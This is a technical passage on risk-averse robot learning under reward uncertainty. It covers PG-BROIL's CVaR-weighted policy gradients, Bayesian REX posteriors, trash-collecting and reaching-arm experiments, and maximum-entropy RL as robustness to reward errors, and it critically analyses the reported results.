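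| Return of the shortcut | −2.8 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| Return of the detour | −4.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 |
| Margin of the shortcut | 1.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Margin of the detour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that maximizes its worst-case return takes the shortcut, because white cells might be nearly as costly as red ones and the detour crosses more white cells. If it instead maximizes its worst-case margin over the demonstrator, it takes the detour, which is certain to do as well as the demonstrator. The margin gives every hypothesis the same reference point, much as the training feature counts did in Lavaland.

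A small grid experiment produced the same contrast. The robot saw one demonstration, which avoided red cells but did not cover the part of the grid that had a shortcut through red. With 2,000 posterior samples, α = 0.95 and λ = 0, the return version took a shortcut through one red cell, while the margin version avoided red entirely. As λ increased, the margin version crossed red too. A designer who wants the robot to stay close to what people showed it should therefore use the margin version, since setting λ to 0 is not enough on its own.

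On this grid, BROIL also had a better average and a better tail than two established methods, one that plans for the worst reward and one that ignores risk. But the experimenters measured both quantities under the posterior that BROIL had optimised, without choosing a true reward. The result shows that the linear program works as intended, but it is not evidence about how often the posterior misleads a robot.

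### Policy gradients for continuous movement

A robot that moves continuously has no finite list of states, and it may not know its transition probabilities. Policy-gradient methods work without either. They represent the policy by adjustable parameters θ, often the weights of a neural network, run the policy, and change θ to make the actions that worked well more likely. PG-BROIL repeats the following steps.

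1. Run the current policy several times and record the trajectories.
2. Score every trajectory under every hypothesis rᵢ. The average score under rᵢ is vᵢ, the policy's estimated return if rᵢ is the true reward.
3. Find σ. The function f consists of straight segments that meet at the values vᵢ, so it is enough to calculate f at each of these and take the highest.
4. Give hypothesis i the weight cᵢ = pᵢ·[λ + (1 − λ)/q] if vᵢ is at or below σ, and cᵢ = pᵢ·λ otherwise.
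5. Update θ in the direction of the average, over the recorded trajectories, of Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)·Σᵢ cᵢAᵢ(sₜ, aₜ).

The advantage Aᵢ measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in a given state, under hypothesis i. An action becomes more likely if the weighted sum of its advantages is positive. At λ = 1, the weights are the posterior probabilities, and the method becomes ordinary policy-gradient learning with the mean reward. At lower λ, the hypotheses under which the current policy does badly have more influence.

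Scoring each trajectory many times takes extra computation but no extra driving, which usually uses the most resources. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* points out that methods that apply CVaR to the trajectories themselves learn only from the worst fraction of runs. With q = 5%, they use 5 runs out of 100, while PG-BROIL learns from all 100 because its tail consists of reward hypotheses.

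Step 2 averages over good and bad luck within each hypothesis before the robot calculates CVaR, so the robot is cautious only about what people want, not about chance events. It would accept a route that tips it over on one run in ten if the average return were high enough. A designer who also worries about accidents needs a separate safeguard.

### The grey region

The point robot starts at a fixed position and pushes itself towards a goal at the centre of the map, with drag and small random disturbances affecting its motion. Grey regions lie between the start and the goal. Javed and colleagues suggest thinking of them as grass, which is usually easy to cross but may hide mud or holes. At each time step, the robot loses points according to its squared distance from the goal and gains b points if it is in a grey region. It does not know b:

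| b | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The reward formula printed in the paper subtracts b, so b = −500 would be a bonus of 500, and crossing would be slightly bad on average. But the paper's text describes a region that is good on average, with a small chance of being very bad. The calculations here follow the text and add b.

The mean of b is −25 − 2 + 0 + 12 + 20 = 5, so a risk-neutral robot treats the grey region as rewarding. The worst tenth of the distribution is split equally between −500 and −40, which average −270. Suppose that crossing takes one step in the grey and that driving round it loses 150 points through the extra distance. Crossing scores 5λ − 270(1 − λ) and the detour scores −150, so the robot crosses if λ is above 120/275, or about 0.44.

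The algorithm reaches the same figures through its weights. If the current policy crosses, the returns are the five values of b, apart from the distance terms that all hypotheses share. With q = 0.1, f is −500 at σ = −500, −270 at both −40 and 0, −350 at 40 and −400 at 50. The maximum is −270, as expected. With σ = −40 and λ = 0.5, the two bad hypotheses each get a weight of 0.05 × (0.5 + 5) = 0.275, and the other three get 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. The weighted average of b is −132.5. The robot therefore learns as if a step on grey lost 132.5 points for certain, which is still less than it would lose by taking the detour.

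The choice of α matters at least as much as the choice of λ.

| Worst fraction | α | CVaR of one grey step | Robot crosses if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | −135 | always |
| 10% | 0.90 | −270 | λ > 0.44 |
| 4% | 0.96 | −500 | λ > 0.69 |

Javed and colleagues found that λ had little or no effect on behaviour when α was 0.8 or lower, which fits the first row. In the point-robot experiment they set α to 0.96, so the tail contained only the −500 hypothesis.

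A real crossing probably takes more than one step. Because b is the same at every step, ten steps on grey are worth 50 points on average and −5,000 in the tail. At α = 0.96, the robot would then cross only if λ were above 0.96. So with the same posterior and λ, the robot can cross a narrow strip but avoid a wide one.

As the objective suggests, the trained robots went straight through the grey when λ was near 1, avoided some of it at λ = 0.45, and took a longer path around almost all of it at low values. The change was gradual because a robot can also cross the edge of a region, accepting a few steps on grey for a shorter route. As λ fell, the average return fell and CVaR rose, except at the very bottom of the range.

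The same pattern appeared in CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole. Javed and colleagues set the reward to b times the cart's position, with seven equally likely values of b from −1 to 0.2. One unit to the left of centre, the reward is 0.4 on average and −0.2 in the worst case, so moving left is worthwhile only if λ exceeds a third. With lower λ, the cart's policy had a somewhat lower average reward but a better CVaR.

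### Instability when only the tail counts

At λ = 0 the point robot had both a lower average return and a lower CVaR than at λ = 0.2. Training must have failed to find the best policy at λ = 0. The robot maximises CVaR alone at that setting, so the best policy would have the highest CVaR available.

Javed and colleagues suspect that the cause is the abrupt change in weight when a hypothesis enters or leaves the tail. To test this, they replaced CVaR with the entropic risk measure, which Hahami and colleagues later derived for language models. This rule weights each hypothesis in proportion to pᵢ·exp(−a·vᵢ), where a sets the degree of caution, so the weights change continuously. The results were similar overall, which makes the abrupt change a less convincing explanation. However, at λ = 0 and 0.2 the robot drove through the edge of the grey region with the entropic measure, whereas it stayed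 out with CVaR.

The weights in step 4 have another flaw. The exact formula for CVaR counts the hypothesis at the boundary only as far as needed to fill the tail, so the weights always add up to 1, but step 4 counts it in full, so its weights can add up to more than 1. In the point-robot experiment, the −500 hypothesis has a probability of 5% and the tail is only 4% wide, so at λ = 0 the weights add up to 1.25. If no trajectory in a batch touches the grey, the five returns are identical, so every hypothesis counts as part of the tail and the total jumps to 25. Unless the software rescales the advantages, the updates become 20 times larger as soon as the robot learns to stay out. This may have contributed to the instability with CVaR, but it cannot explain problems with the entropic rule, whose weights always add up to 1.

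*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (Wang, Lin and Zhou, 2025) gives a more general gradient formula that avoids the flaw. In this formula, the gradient of a coherent risk measure is a weighted average of the ordinary gradients, with weights from the least favourable permitted reweighting of the posterior. These weights add up to 1 by construction. The paper also proves that the resulting algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the policy. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, with uncertainty about the transition probabilities instead of the reward.

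### Rewards from ranked demonstrations

In the grey-region task, the experimenters supplied the probabilities of the hypotheses. To obtain a posterior from people, Javed and colleagues used Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), a method from Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Its evidence consists of pairs of recorded runs and a judgement about which run in each pair is better. If Φᵢ and Φⱼ are the feature totals of two runs, the probability that a person with weights w prefers run j is

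exp(β w·Φⱼ) / [exp(β w·Φᵢ) + exp(β w·Φⱼ)].

Multiplying these probabilities over all pairs gives the likelihood of w, and a sampling algorithm then draws weights from the posterior.

Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood for demonstrations requires the robot to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward. Here the robot adds up the features of each run once, then only multiplies and compares numbers for each candidate. For Atari games, Brown, Coleman and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. They estimate that the older method would need more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor for a single sample. Their features came from a neural network that they had trained beforehand and kept fixed, so the posterior covers only the weights in its last layer and leaves out any uncertainty about the features.

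Comparisons also let a robot learn from mediocre demonstrations. In small grid worlds, Bayesian REX did better than the older method when all the demonstrations were flawed but ranked, and worse when there were more than five optimal demonstrations and no rankings.

The Atari results are a good argument for looking at the tail. In the shooting game Beam Rider, a policy that never did anything survived until the emulator timed out, after almost 100,000 steps. The learned reward function gave a small positive reward for each step of survival, so the idle policy had the highest average predicted return, 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four trained players. Its true score was 0. The fifth percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained player. A robot that planned with the mean reward would have preferred the idle policy, but even a modest weight on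 the tail would have ruled it out.

In Breakout, by contrast, where a player knocks out rows of bricks with a ball, a policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, about ten times as many as the best of the four partly trained demonstrators. But its fifth percentile was −370, because the demonstrators had never reached the upper rows of bricks and the posterior gave some probability to hitting them being bad. The idle policy scored no points but had a fifth percentile of 1.0, so it looked much better by that measure alone. After the experimenters added one run from each of these two policies to the rankings, the fifth percentile rose to 289 for the trained policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one, putting them in the right order.

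### Collecting trash after three comparisons

The trash-collecting robot, TrashBot, moves like the point robot but without random disturbances. It should pick up pieces of trash in a white area and stay out of the grey border around it. A new piece appears at a random place in the white area whenever the robot collects one. The reward is a weighted sum of three features: being in the grey, being in the white, and picking up trash. One experimenter recorded runs while steering the robot by remote control, and ranked three pairs of them.

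Three comparisons can leave much uncertainty about a person's reward function. If the better run in a pair collected five pieces of trash and spent 95 steps in the white, while the worse run collected none and spent 75 steps in the white, a person who cares only about trash would prefer the first run, and so would a person who cares only about staying in the white. With β = 1 and a weight of 1 on the feature each person cares about, the likelihood of that preference is above 0.99 in both cases.

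Javed and colleagues trained each method with 10 random seeds and tested each result on 100 runs of 100 steps. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Method | Pieces of trash | Steps in the grey |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| Mean reward from Bayesian REX | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.8 | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

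The mean-reward row is the most informative comparison, because that robot had the same kind of posterior as PG-BROIL and differed only in how it used the posterior. PG-BROIL collected about five times as much trash. RAIL, an imitation method that applies CVaR to trajectories under a single learned reward, collected only 1.1 pieces, so being cautious about variation between trajectories, rather than about uncertainty in the reward, did not help.

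Javed and colleagues explain the gap by inspecting the learned weights. The mean reward function penalised the grey but gave about as much reward for a step in the white as for a piece of trash, so the robot could earn nearly all the available reward by staying where it was. Many individual reward hypotheses gave the white a negative weight, so a robot that hedges against them cannot rely on standing still.

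The difference between the two robots also seems to come partly from training. If w is the shared weight on white and trash, and every step outside the grey is in the white, then on an average run the risk-neutral robot earned 98.8w + 1.6w = 100.4w before any penalty for the grey. PG-BROIL's robot earned 99.9w + 8.4w = 108.3w, with a smaller penalty. PG-BROIL's policy was therefore better even by the mean reward, which the risk-neutral robot was trying to maximise. With perfect optimisation, the risk-neutral robot would have collected trash too. Training failed to find that policy, probably because trash added so little to what the robot earned by staying in the white.

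PG-BROIL made the incentive clearer. The posterior had only 20 samples and α was 0.95, so the tail was a single hypothesis and CVaR was the worst case. At λ = 0.8, that hypothesis had a weight of 0.24 and each of the others had 0.04. For example, if the mean reward weights on white and trash are both 0.4, and the worst hypothesis has −0.3 for white and 0.6 for trash, the robot learns from weights of 0.26 and 0.44. A piece of trash is then worth 1.7 steps in the white instead of one. The result is good evidence that the soft-robust objective can improve learned behaviour, but weaker evidence that the mean reward was the wrong thing to optimise.

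In a second comparison in the appendix, with the same amount of training, PG-BROIL collected 9.2 pieces of trash but spent 2.0 steps in the grey. Its advantage in trash collection appears reliable, but its near-perfect avoidance of the grey may depend on the run.

### Choosing λ without knowing the true reward

The TrashBot figures are for the best λ that Javed and colleagues tried. They chose it by the amount of trash collected and the time spent in the grey, which only someone who knows the true goal can measure. With the entropic measure, the best value was 0.7. In an Atari boxing game, where PG-BROIL scored 23.9 and no other method scored above 1.7, the best λ was 0.3. The reported scores therefore show what the method can achieve with a well-chosen λ, and a designer who has to fix λ beforehand should expect somewhat lower ones. The best values ranged from 0.3 to 0.8, so they offer little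 guidance about a default.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik intended λ to express how much risk is acceptable in a task. For example, a self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road should assume the worst, but a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor can carry on. A designer can also train policies at several values of λ, calculate the average return and CVaR of each under the posterior, and choose among them. The designer doesn't need the true reward to do this, but the posterior must be reasonable. The designer also wouldn't have noticed that the mean-reward TrashBot was badly trained without comparing the policies with one another.

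### Adversaries and regret in recent work

PG-BROIL combines a posterior over rewards, a tail objective and continuous control, while recent methods tend to have only one or two of these. Bajgar and colleagues planned cautiously with a learned reward posterior, but on small grids. Other methods train a policy against an adversary that picks a bad reward from a permitted set, without assigning probabilities to the rewards. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, the set contains rewards with a given correlation to the proxy. On a small test problem with 20 altered rewards, the resulting policy had the highest average reward at every level of correlation, so training for the worst case did not lower average performance there.

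*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a substantial share of such an adversary's changes to the reward function lowered the score without testing the policy, because they left the ranking of policies unchanged. One example is adding reward for moving to a state and subtracting the same amount for leaving it. Removing changes of this kind led to higher worst-case returns. In a movement task where altered rewards sometimes favoured going backwards, it also made performance decline less as the alterations grew. In BROIL, measuring the margin over a demonstrator already cancels any constant added to every policy's return under a hypothesis.

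Minimax regret also cancels such constants. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies policies that learn a proxy goal because it coincides with the intended goal during training. It proves that a policy can still pursue the proxy in new situations if it nearly maximises expected value, but not if it nearly minimises the largest expected regret. In grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust than training on randomly generated levels, although they did not always find the minimax-regret policy.

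## A two-joint arm reaching past a region of unknown value

The point robot could push itself in any direction, and its reward depended only on its position. Javed and colleagues also tested PG-BROIL on a two-joint arm, which had to move its tip to a goal position while a large circle of unknown value sometimes lay in the way. They adapted the arm from Reacher, a task in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a collection of simulated control problems. The arm has two rigid links that move in a plane, and the controller applies one torque at the shoulder and another at the elbow.

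### How reaching differs from moving a point

The controller moves the tip only by turning the joints. If the links have lengths l₁ and l₂, the shoulder is at angle θ₁ and the elbow bends by θ₂, the tip is at

x = l₁ cos θ₁ + l₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂), y = l₁ sin θ₁ + l₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂).

Suppose both links are 1 metre long and the elbow is bent by 90°, which puts the tip 1.41 metres from the shoulder. The simplest movement for the joints is to turn the shoulder alone, and a 90° turn carries the tip along an arc. The straight line between the same two points passes 1 metre from the shoulder, so to follow it the arm must bend the elbow to 120° by the halfway point and then open it again. A circle with a radius of 0.3 metres, centred on the middle of that line, blocks the straight path but not the arc, which passes 0.41 metres from the circle's centre. If the circle lay on the arc instead, the arm would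 have to move both joints together to avoid it.

Momentum can also carry the tip into the circle, just as the mean-reward TrashBot, a point robot, sometimes slid into the grey because it had built up too much speed. But an arm's braking distance changes with its posture. If all the arm's mass were at the tip, a given shoulder torque would stop a tip moving at a given speed within the same angle at any reach, so a tip 2 metres from the shoulder would travel twice as far while braking as a tip 1 metre away. A torque at one joint usually accelerates the other joint as well. PG-BROIL does not need equations for these effects because it learns from trial runs, but a cautious arm has to learn to slow down or keep its distance.

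The reward depends only on the tip, so the links can sweep across the circle without affecting it. Javed and colleagues suggest thinking of the circle as part of a table where the arm might damage itself or break something. On a real table, the elbow could break a glass as easily as the tip could, so the designer would need a feature that covers the whole arm.

### A circle that is probably worth entering

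In the first experiment, Javed and colleagues gave the arm the probabilities directly. Outside the circle, the reward penalises the distance between the tip and the goal. Inside, the arm has an 80% chance of a bonus of 2, a 10% chance of a penalty of 2, and a 10% chance of no change. A step in the circle is therefore worth 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 on average, and −2 over the worst tenth. With the tail set to that tenth, PG-BROIL's objective values the step at

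1.4λ − 2(1 − λ) = 3.4λ − 2,

which is positive only if λ is above about 0.59. Below that value the arm may still cross, if going round would lose more.

The circle's value is unknown but fixed throughout each run, since the algorithm, PG-BROIL, scores each whole run under one fixed hypothesis at a time. The appendix does not state this directly, and the description above could also mean that the value is redrawn at random at every step. In that case, the arm would not be uncertain about its reward function. PG-BROIL would average over the random draws, leaving a single hypothesis worth 1.4 per step, and λ would make no difference.

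λ did make a difference. The share of episodes in which the arm entered the circle fell as λ fell, which fits a fixed value. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* uses the other kind of test, a maze in which visiting a red state brings a random reward, so that caution there concerns chance.

Javed and colleagues show the entry rates only in a plot. They report average return and CVaR for the cart and the point robot, but not for this arm. Their results show that caution changed the arm's behaviour in the expected direction, but not how much return the cautious arm gave up or whether it still reached the goal.

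Entry rates also don't show how long the arm stays in the circle, because an episode with a brief crossing and an episode spent entirely in the circle both count as one entry. The arm earns nothing at the goal, where the distance penalty is zero, while each step in the circle earns 1.4 on average minus the penalty. Unless the goal is far enough away for the penalty to outweigh that reward, a risk-neutral arm should stop in the circle and never go on to the goal. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* reports a similar difficulty in movement tasks. Policies could earn high returns by wandering near the start, so it was unclear what risk-averse behaviour would look like.

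### Demonstrations that never touch the circle

In the second experiment, the arm had to learn the reward from five comparisons between demonstrations. Javed and colleagues trained a separate agent for 100 episodes, saved its policy after each episode, and picked six of the resulting demonstrations with clearly different rewards. They ranked these by the true reward and compared each with the next. No person judged the demonstrations, so the comparisons contain no human error.

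In the demonstrations, the circle was far from the target and the arm never entered it. Javed and colleagues then trained and tested the new policies in scenes with random targets, where the circle sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The learned reward had two features, one for whether the tip was at the target and one for whether it was in the circle.

The comparisons provide no evidence about the circle, just as training maps without lava provided none about lava. The posterior samples all had a strongly positive weight on the target, but the weight on the circle varied from −1 to +1. These end points must be approximate, because the method scales each pair of weights to a fixed total size, and a weight of exactly 1 on the circle would make the target's weight zero.

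The average weight on the circle was nevertheless positive, probably by accident. The comparisons fit a positive weight and a negative weight of the same size equally well, so with a prior that treats both signs alike, the exact posterior mean is zero. But the arm used only 20 samples. If their weights on the circle were independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1, their average would typically be about 0.13 above or below zero. A different set of samples could have made the mean-reward arm avoid the circle.

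The learned reward has no penalty for distance, and every position outside the target and the circle is worth zero. Even a small average weight of 0.13 therefore makes the circle attractive to an arm that has not yet found the target.

The best-fit reward has the same problem. The exact best fit puts all the weight on the target, but the alternatives fit the data almost as well. If the better demonstration spent 40 more steps at the target, a target weight of 0.5 is already enough to predict the comparison with near certainty. The reward the sampling algorithm found also had a positive weight on the circle.

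### What the arms did

Each test episode lasted 200 steps. The figures are averages over three random seeds and 100 test episodes, with standard deviations.

| Method | Steps in the circle | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's actions | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| Single best-fit reward | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
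| Mean reward | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.15 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

GAIL trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations, and RAIL is its risk-averse variant. Both stayed out of the circle about as well as PG-BROIL but hardly ever reached the target, so a low time in the circle (first column) means little without a high time at the target (second column). PG-BROIL and the mean-reward arm used the same kind of posterior and spent similar amounts of time at the target. They differed mainly in how long they spent in the circle.

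The tail was again the worst tenth, here two of the 20 samples. At λ = 0.15, each of those two has a training weight of about 0.43, and each of the others has less than 0.01. Suppose the circle's weight averages 0.1 over all 20 samples and −0.8 over the two in the tail. The arm then learns as if the circle's weight were 0.15 × 0.1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = −0.67. With these numbers, any λ below 0.89 would turn the attraction into a penalty.

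The large standard deviations come from uneven behaviour across episodes. An arm that spent 104 steps in the circle in 13% of its episodes, and none in the rest, would have almost the same average and standard deviation as the mean-reward arm. Spending 32 steps there in 5% of episodes, and none in the rest, would similarly match PG-BROIL. Episodes with the same seed share a trained policy, so the comparison rests on three training runs per method, and one bad run could account for much of the difference between the methods. If all 300 episodes were independent, the difference in the circle would be nearly six standard errors, and the difference at the target only 1.4.

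Long stays in the circle also suggest that the mean-reward arm had not fully learned to maximize its own reward. Its reward function gave weight to the target, and if that weight was well above the circle's, the best plan was to cross the circle where convenient and spend the remaining time at the target. The best-fit arm seems more clearly poorly trained, since it spent more time in the circle than at the target. As with TrashBot, the pessimistic objective may have helped partly by making training easier.

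Scaling the weights can also lead a cautious arm into the circle. Suppose one sample has weights of 0.6 on the target and 0.8 on the circle, and another has 0.9 and −0.44. An arm that spends 100 steps at the target and avoids the circle gets a return of 60 under the first sample and 90 under the second. Five extra steps in the circle would raise the lower return to 64, so a worst-case planner would enter even though the samples disagree about whether the circle is good. If the posterior is symmetric, there is about a one in four chance that both samples in the tail for an arm that stays out favour the circle. Measuring the arm's margin over a demonstrator who also spent 100 steps at the target would remove the effect, because both margins would start at zero and entering would lower one of them to −2.2. Javed and colleagues derive this version in their appendix, but the standard form of their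 algorithm uses the plain return.

The paper reports only λ = 0.15 for this experiment and does not explain the choice. This value is lower than those that worked best for TrashBot and the boxing game, and close to the range where training became unstable for the point robot. The experiment also counts time in the circle as a failure, although the evidence does not show that the circle is bad. If the owner liked the arm passing through it, the mean-reward arm would have behaved better. The experiment was simulated, and the designer had already supplied a feature for the circle, so the arm did not have to discover that the region was unfamiliar.

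An arm that learns its reward from raw observations would have to represent that unfamiliarity itself. Bajgar and colleagues train their approximate posterior only at states they supply data for, and they recommend adding states that the expert never visited, for example from the robot's own trial runs. Without such states, the posterior may be unreliable where a cautious planner needs it.

### Filling the gap in later work

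Recent arm experiments mostly try to get missing evidence instead of planning around its absence. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a seven-joint arm whose teacher keeps a coffee cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The teacher may not care about the laptop or may not have paid attention to it. Their model multiplies each feature's weight by the teacher's attention to that feature, so when attention is zero, every value of that weight fits the demonstrations equally well.

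Merker and colleagues look for such features by measuring their variance across demonstrations, since people hold the things they attend to fairly constant. They compare each variance with simulations in which an arm either optimises the feature or ignores it. This suits the laptop, but Javed's circle would be difficult. Its count was zero in every demonstration, so its variance was also zero, as it would be if people were attending closely to the circle. The test could detect that the demonstrations were uninformative only if, in the simulations, an arm that ignored the circle also stayed out of it.

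A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), changes the posterior itself. It keeps the learned weights for well-taught features and replaces the belief about each neglected feature with a flat one centred on zero. This would have prevented the accidental attraction to the circle. But the arm still ranks trajectories by the mean weights, so it ignores a neglected feature instead of avoiding it, and relies on a person's answers to supply the weight. The corrected belief led to 13.0% higher reward than the uncorrected posterior after five questions, averaged over 20 simulated cases. When the diagnosis wrongly flagged a well-taught feature as neglected, the correction erased what the arm had learned about that feature, and the arm did worse until the person's answers restored the information.

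Another remedy is to change the scene. In *CRED* (2026), a robot learns which objects it may hover over and which it should avoid, such as electronics that a spill would damage. The method chooses where to place the objects so that its questions reveal preferences that an ordinary layout would not test.

Common sense can also supply what demonstrations leave out. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, point out that people rarely demonstrate unsafe behaviour, such as holding a knife close to someone. Their score for how safe it is to hold one object at distance d from another is

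P(distance below d | safe) × P(safe).

The first factor comes from seven short videos of one person moving objects around a table, and the second is a language model's estimate of the chance that the pair of objects is safe. If 20% of the distances in the safe videos are below 10 centimetres and the estimated chance is 0.5, the score at 10 centimetres is 0.1. Chen and colleagues found that the combination matched people's judgements better than either factor alone. An arm with such a prior could treat a circle containing a laptop differently from one containing a sponge. But the planner receives a single risk value for each place, so it cannot distinguish a region known to be moderately risky from one where the language model had little basis for its estimate.

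In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026) train policies for mobile robots with arms. An operator can adjust a policy's level of caution while the robot runs, whereas Javed and colleagues trained a separate policy for each λ. That caution applies to the spread of returns under a known reward, so it would not help an arm whose estimate of the circle's reward is wrong.

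## Controllers that are themselves uncertain: random policies and disagreeing policies

PG-BROIL represents its uncertainty as a list of reward hypotheses, separate from the controller it trains. The controller itself can also represent uncertainty. A policy that chooses its actions partly at random has some protection against errors in the reward function, even if it learned from only one reward function. When several policies learn from the same data, their disagreements show where the data did not determine what to do.

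### Why a random policy is robust to some reward changes

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictability to the usual objective. In each state, the policy earns its expected reward plus α·H(π), where

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

The entropy H is 0 if the policy always takes the same action in that state, and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The temperature α sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. Many robot-learning algorithms use this objective, including the popular soft actor-critic. Researchers usually justify it by saying that it helps exploration or makes optimisation easier. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) found these explanations unsatisfying, and showed in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* that maximising the objective exactly solves a particular problem with an uncertain reward.

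Set α to 1, and let an adversary replace the reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) − log q(a | s), where q can be any probability distribution over the actions. Since log q is never positive, every action gets a bonus, which is small where q is high and large where q is low. The policy's expected reward in a state becomes

Σₐ π·r − Σₐ π·log q = Σₐ π·r + H(π) + KL(π‖q).

Only the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals π. The adversary therefore does the most harm by copying the policy, which gives the smallest bonuses to the actions the policy takes most often. This leaves the expected reward plus the entropy.

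Suppose a robot chooses once between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. If p is the probability of the first action, the objective p + H is highest at p = e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.73. The worst q also gives the first action a probability of 0.73, so the changed rewards are 1 − log 0.73 and 0 − log 0.27, which are both about 1.31. The policy therefore earns 1.31 whichever action it takes. A policy that always takes the first action has a robust value of only 1, because the adversary can set q to 1 for that action, which reduces the bonus to zero.

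Only the random policy has the protection. Eysenbach and Levine point out that many researchers train with the entropy bonus and then evaluate a deterministic version of the policy, which loses the protection.

### Which errors the guarantee covers

The guarantee of 1.31 is higher than the better action's original reward of 1 because every reward in the adversary's set is at least as high as the original one. Eysenbach and Levine state this caveat in their appendix. The set does not include the original reward function, under which the random policy earns 0.73 and the deterministic one earns 1.

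Subtracting log 2, or 0.69, from every reward in the set makes the set easier to interpret without changing which policy is best. The set then includes the original rewards (when q is one half for both actions), and the robust values become 0.62 for the random policy and 0.31 for the deterministic one. The adversary can lower one action's reward by up to 0.69, but only if it raises the other's by more. For example, cutting the first action's reward by 0.5 requires raising the second's by at least 1.05. The random policy therefore protects against errors in which the designer has overrated one action and underrated the other.

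A forgotten hazard is a different kind of error. It lowers the reward of one action and leaves the others alone, so it lies outside this set at any temperature. Suppose the garden robot's designer forgot about the moss, so the robot treats crossing as worth 10 and the detour as worth 4. If the owner treasures the moss, crossing is really worth −30. Treating the choice of route as a single action gives these results:

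| Controller | Chance of crossing | Average reward if the owner does not mind | Average reward if the owner treasures the moss |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 99.8% | 10.0 | −29.9 |
| α = 10 | 65% | 7.9 | −18.0 |
| α = 100 | 51% | 7.1 | −13.5 |
| Always detour | 0% | 4 | 4 |

Even a completely random robot would cross half the time, because entropy does not indicate which route is unfamiliar. A robot with a reward posterior and a cautious rule can take the detour every time.

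Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, describe the set slightly differently. They give the adversary a total budget ε, which it can concentrate on the states the policy visits most. A large enough budget brings any hazard into the set, but the guaranteed reward falls by ε too. At a temperature of 1, including a hazard that costs 40 points lowers the guarantee by about 40 points, which a designer could have worked out without any theorem. (As printed, the theorem equates the guarantee with the maximum-entropy objective for some positive ε. The two are equal only when ε is 0, but a constant difference does not affect the choice of policy.)

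Both papers also describe as surprising that raising the temperature α shrinks the set of covered rewards. This holds for the original set, because a higher α forces the adversary to give larger bonuses. Shifting the set to include the original reward makes it grow with α instead, and the largest possible reward cut with two actions is then 0.69α.

### When tossing a coin is a good hedge

Randomness can also help when the robot has an explicit list of reward hypotheses. The coffee-carrying arm had three routes to choose from. Route A earned 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, route B did the reverse, and the compromise route C earned 0.4 under both. If the arm tosses a coin to choose between A and B, it earns 0.5 on average under either hypothesis, which is more than C earns.

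Eysenbach and Levine tested this kind of hedge on ten small problems, each with five actions and five randomly drawn reward functions. Their method looks for a single reward function r* that satisfies Σₐ exp(r*(a) − rᵢ(a)) ≤ 1 for every hypothesis rᵢ. The maximum-entropy objective under r* is then a lower bound on the policy's reward under each hypothesis, and the method maximizes this bound. On a scale where the best possible worst-case reward is 1, it scored 0.91. Rating each action by its lowest reward under any hypothesis and picking the highest-rated one, much like the per-step rule in Lavaland, scored 0.56, while choosing uniformly at random scored 0.60. The per-step approach settled on one action, which usually had a low reward under at least one hypothesis.

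These worst-case figures are averages over the policy's random choices. On a single run, the coin-tossing arm follows A or B and earns 1 or 0. If a reward of 0 meant a broken laptop, the owner might well prefer the guaranteed 0.4. Randomising is a better hedge when the robot repeats a task many times and an occasional failure does little damage, although a robot that repeats a task could also learn from the results.

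A second result in the 2019 paper assumes that the robot does not learn from its attempts. A household robot repeats a chore until it happens to do what the user wanted. If p(i) is the probability that the user wants behaviour i, and the robot tries it with probability π(i) each time, the expected number of attempts is Σᵢ p(i)/π(i). The robot minimises this number by choosing each behaviour with probability proportional to the square root of p(i), which is the maximum-entropy policy for the reward ½ log p(i). For two behaviours with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the robot should try them two thirds and one third of the time, and it needs 1.8 attempts on average. A robot that always tried the more likely behaviour would never finish if the user wanted the other one.

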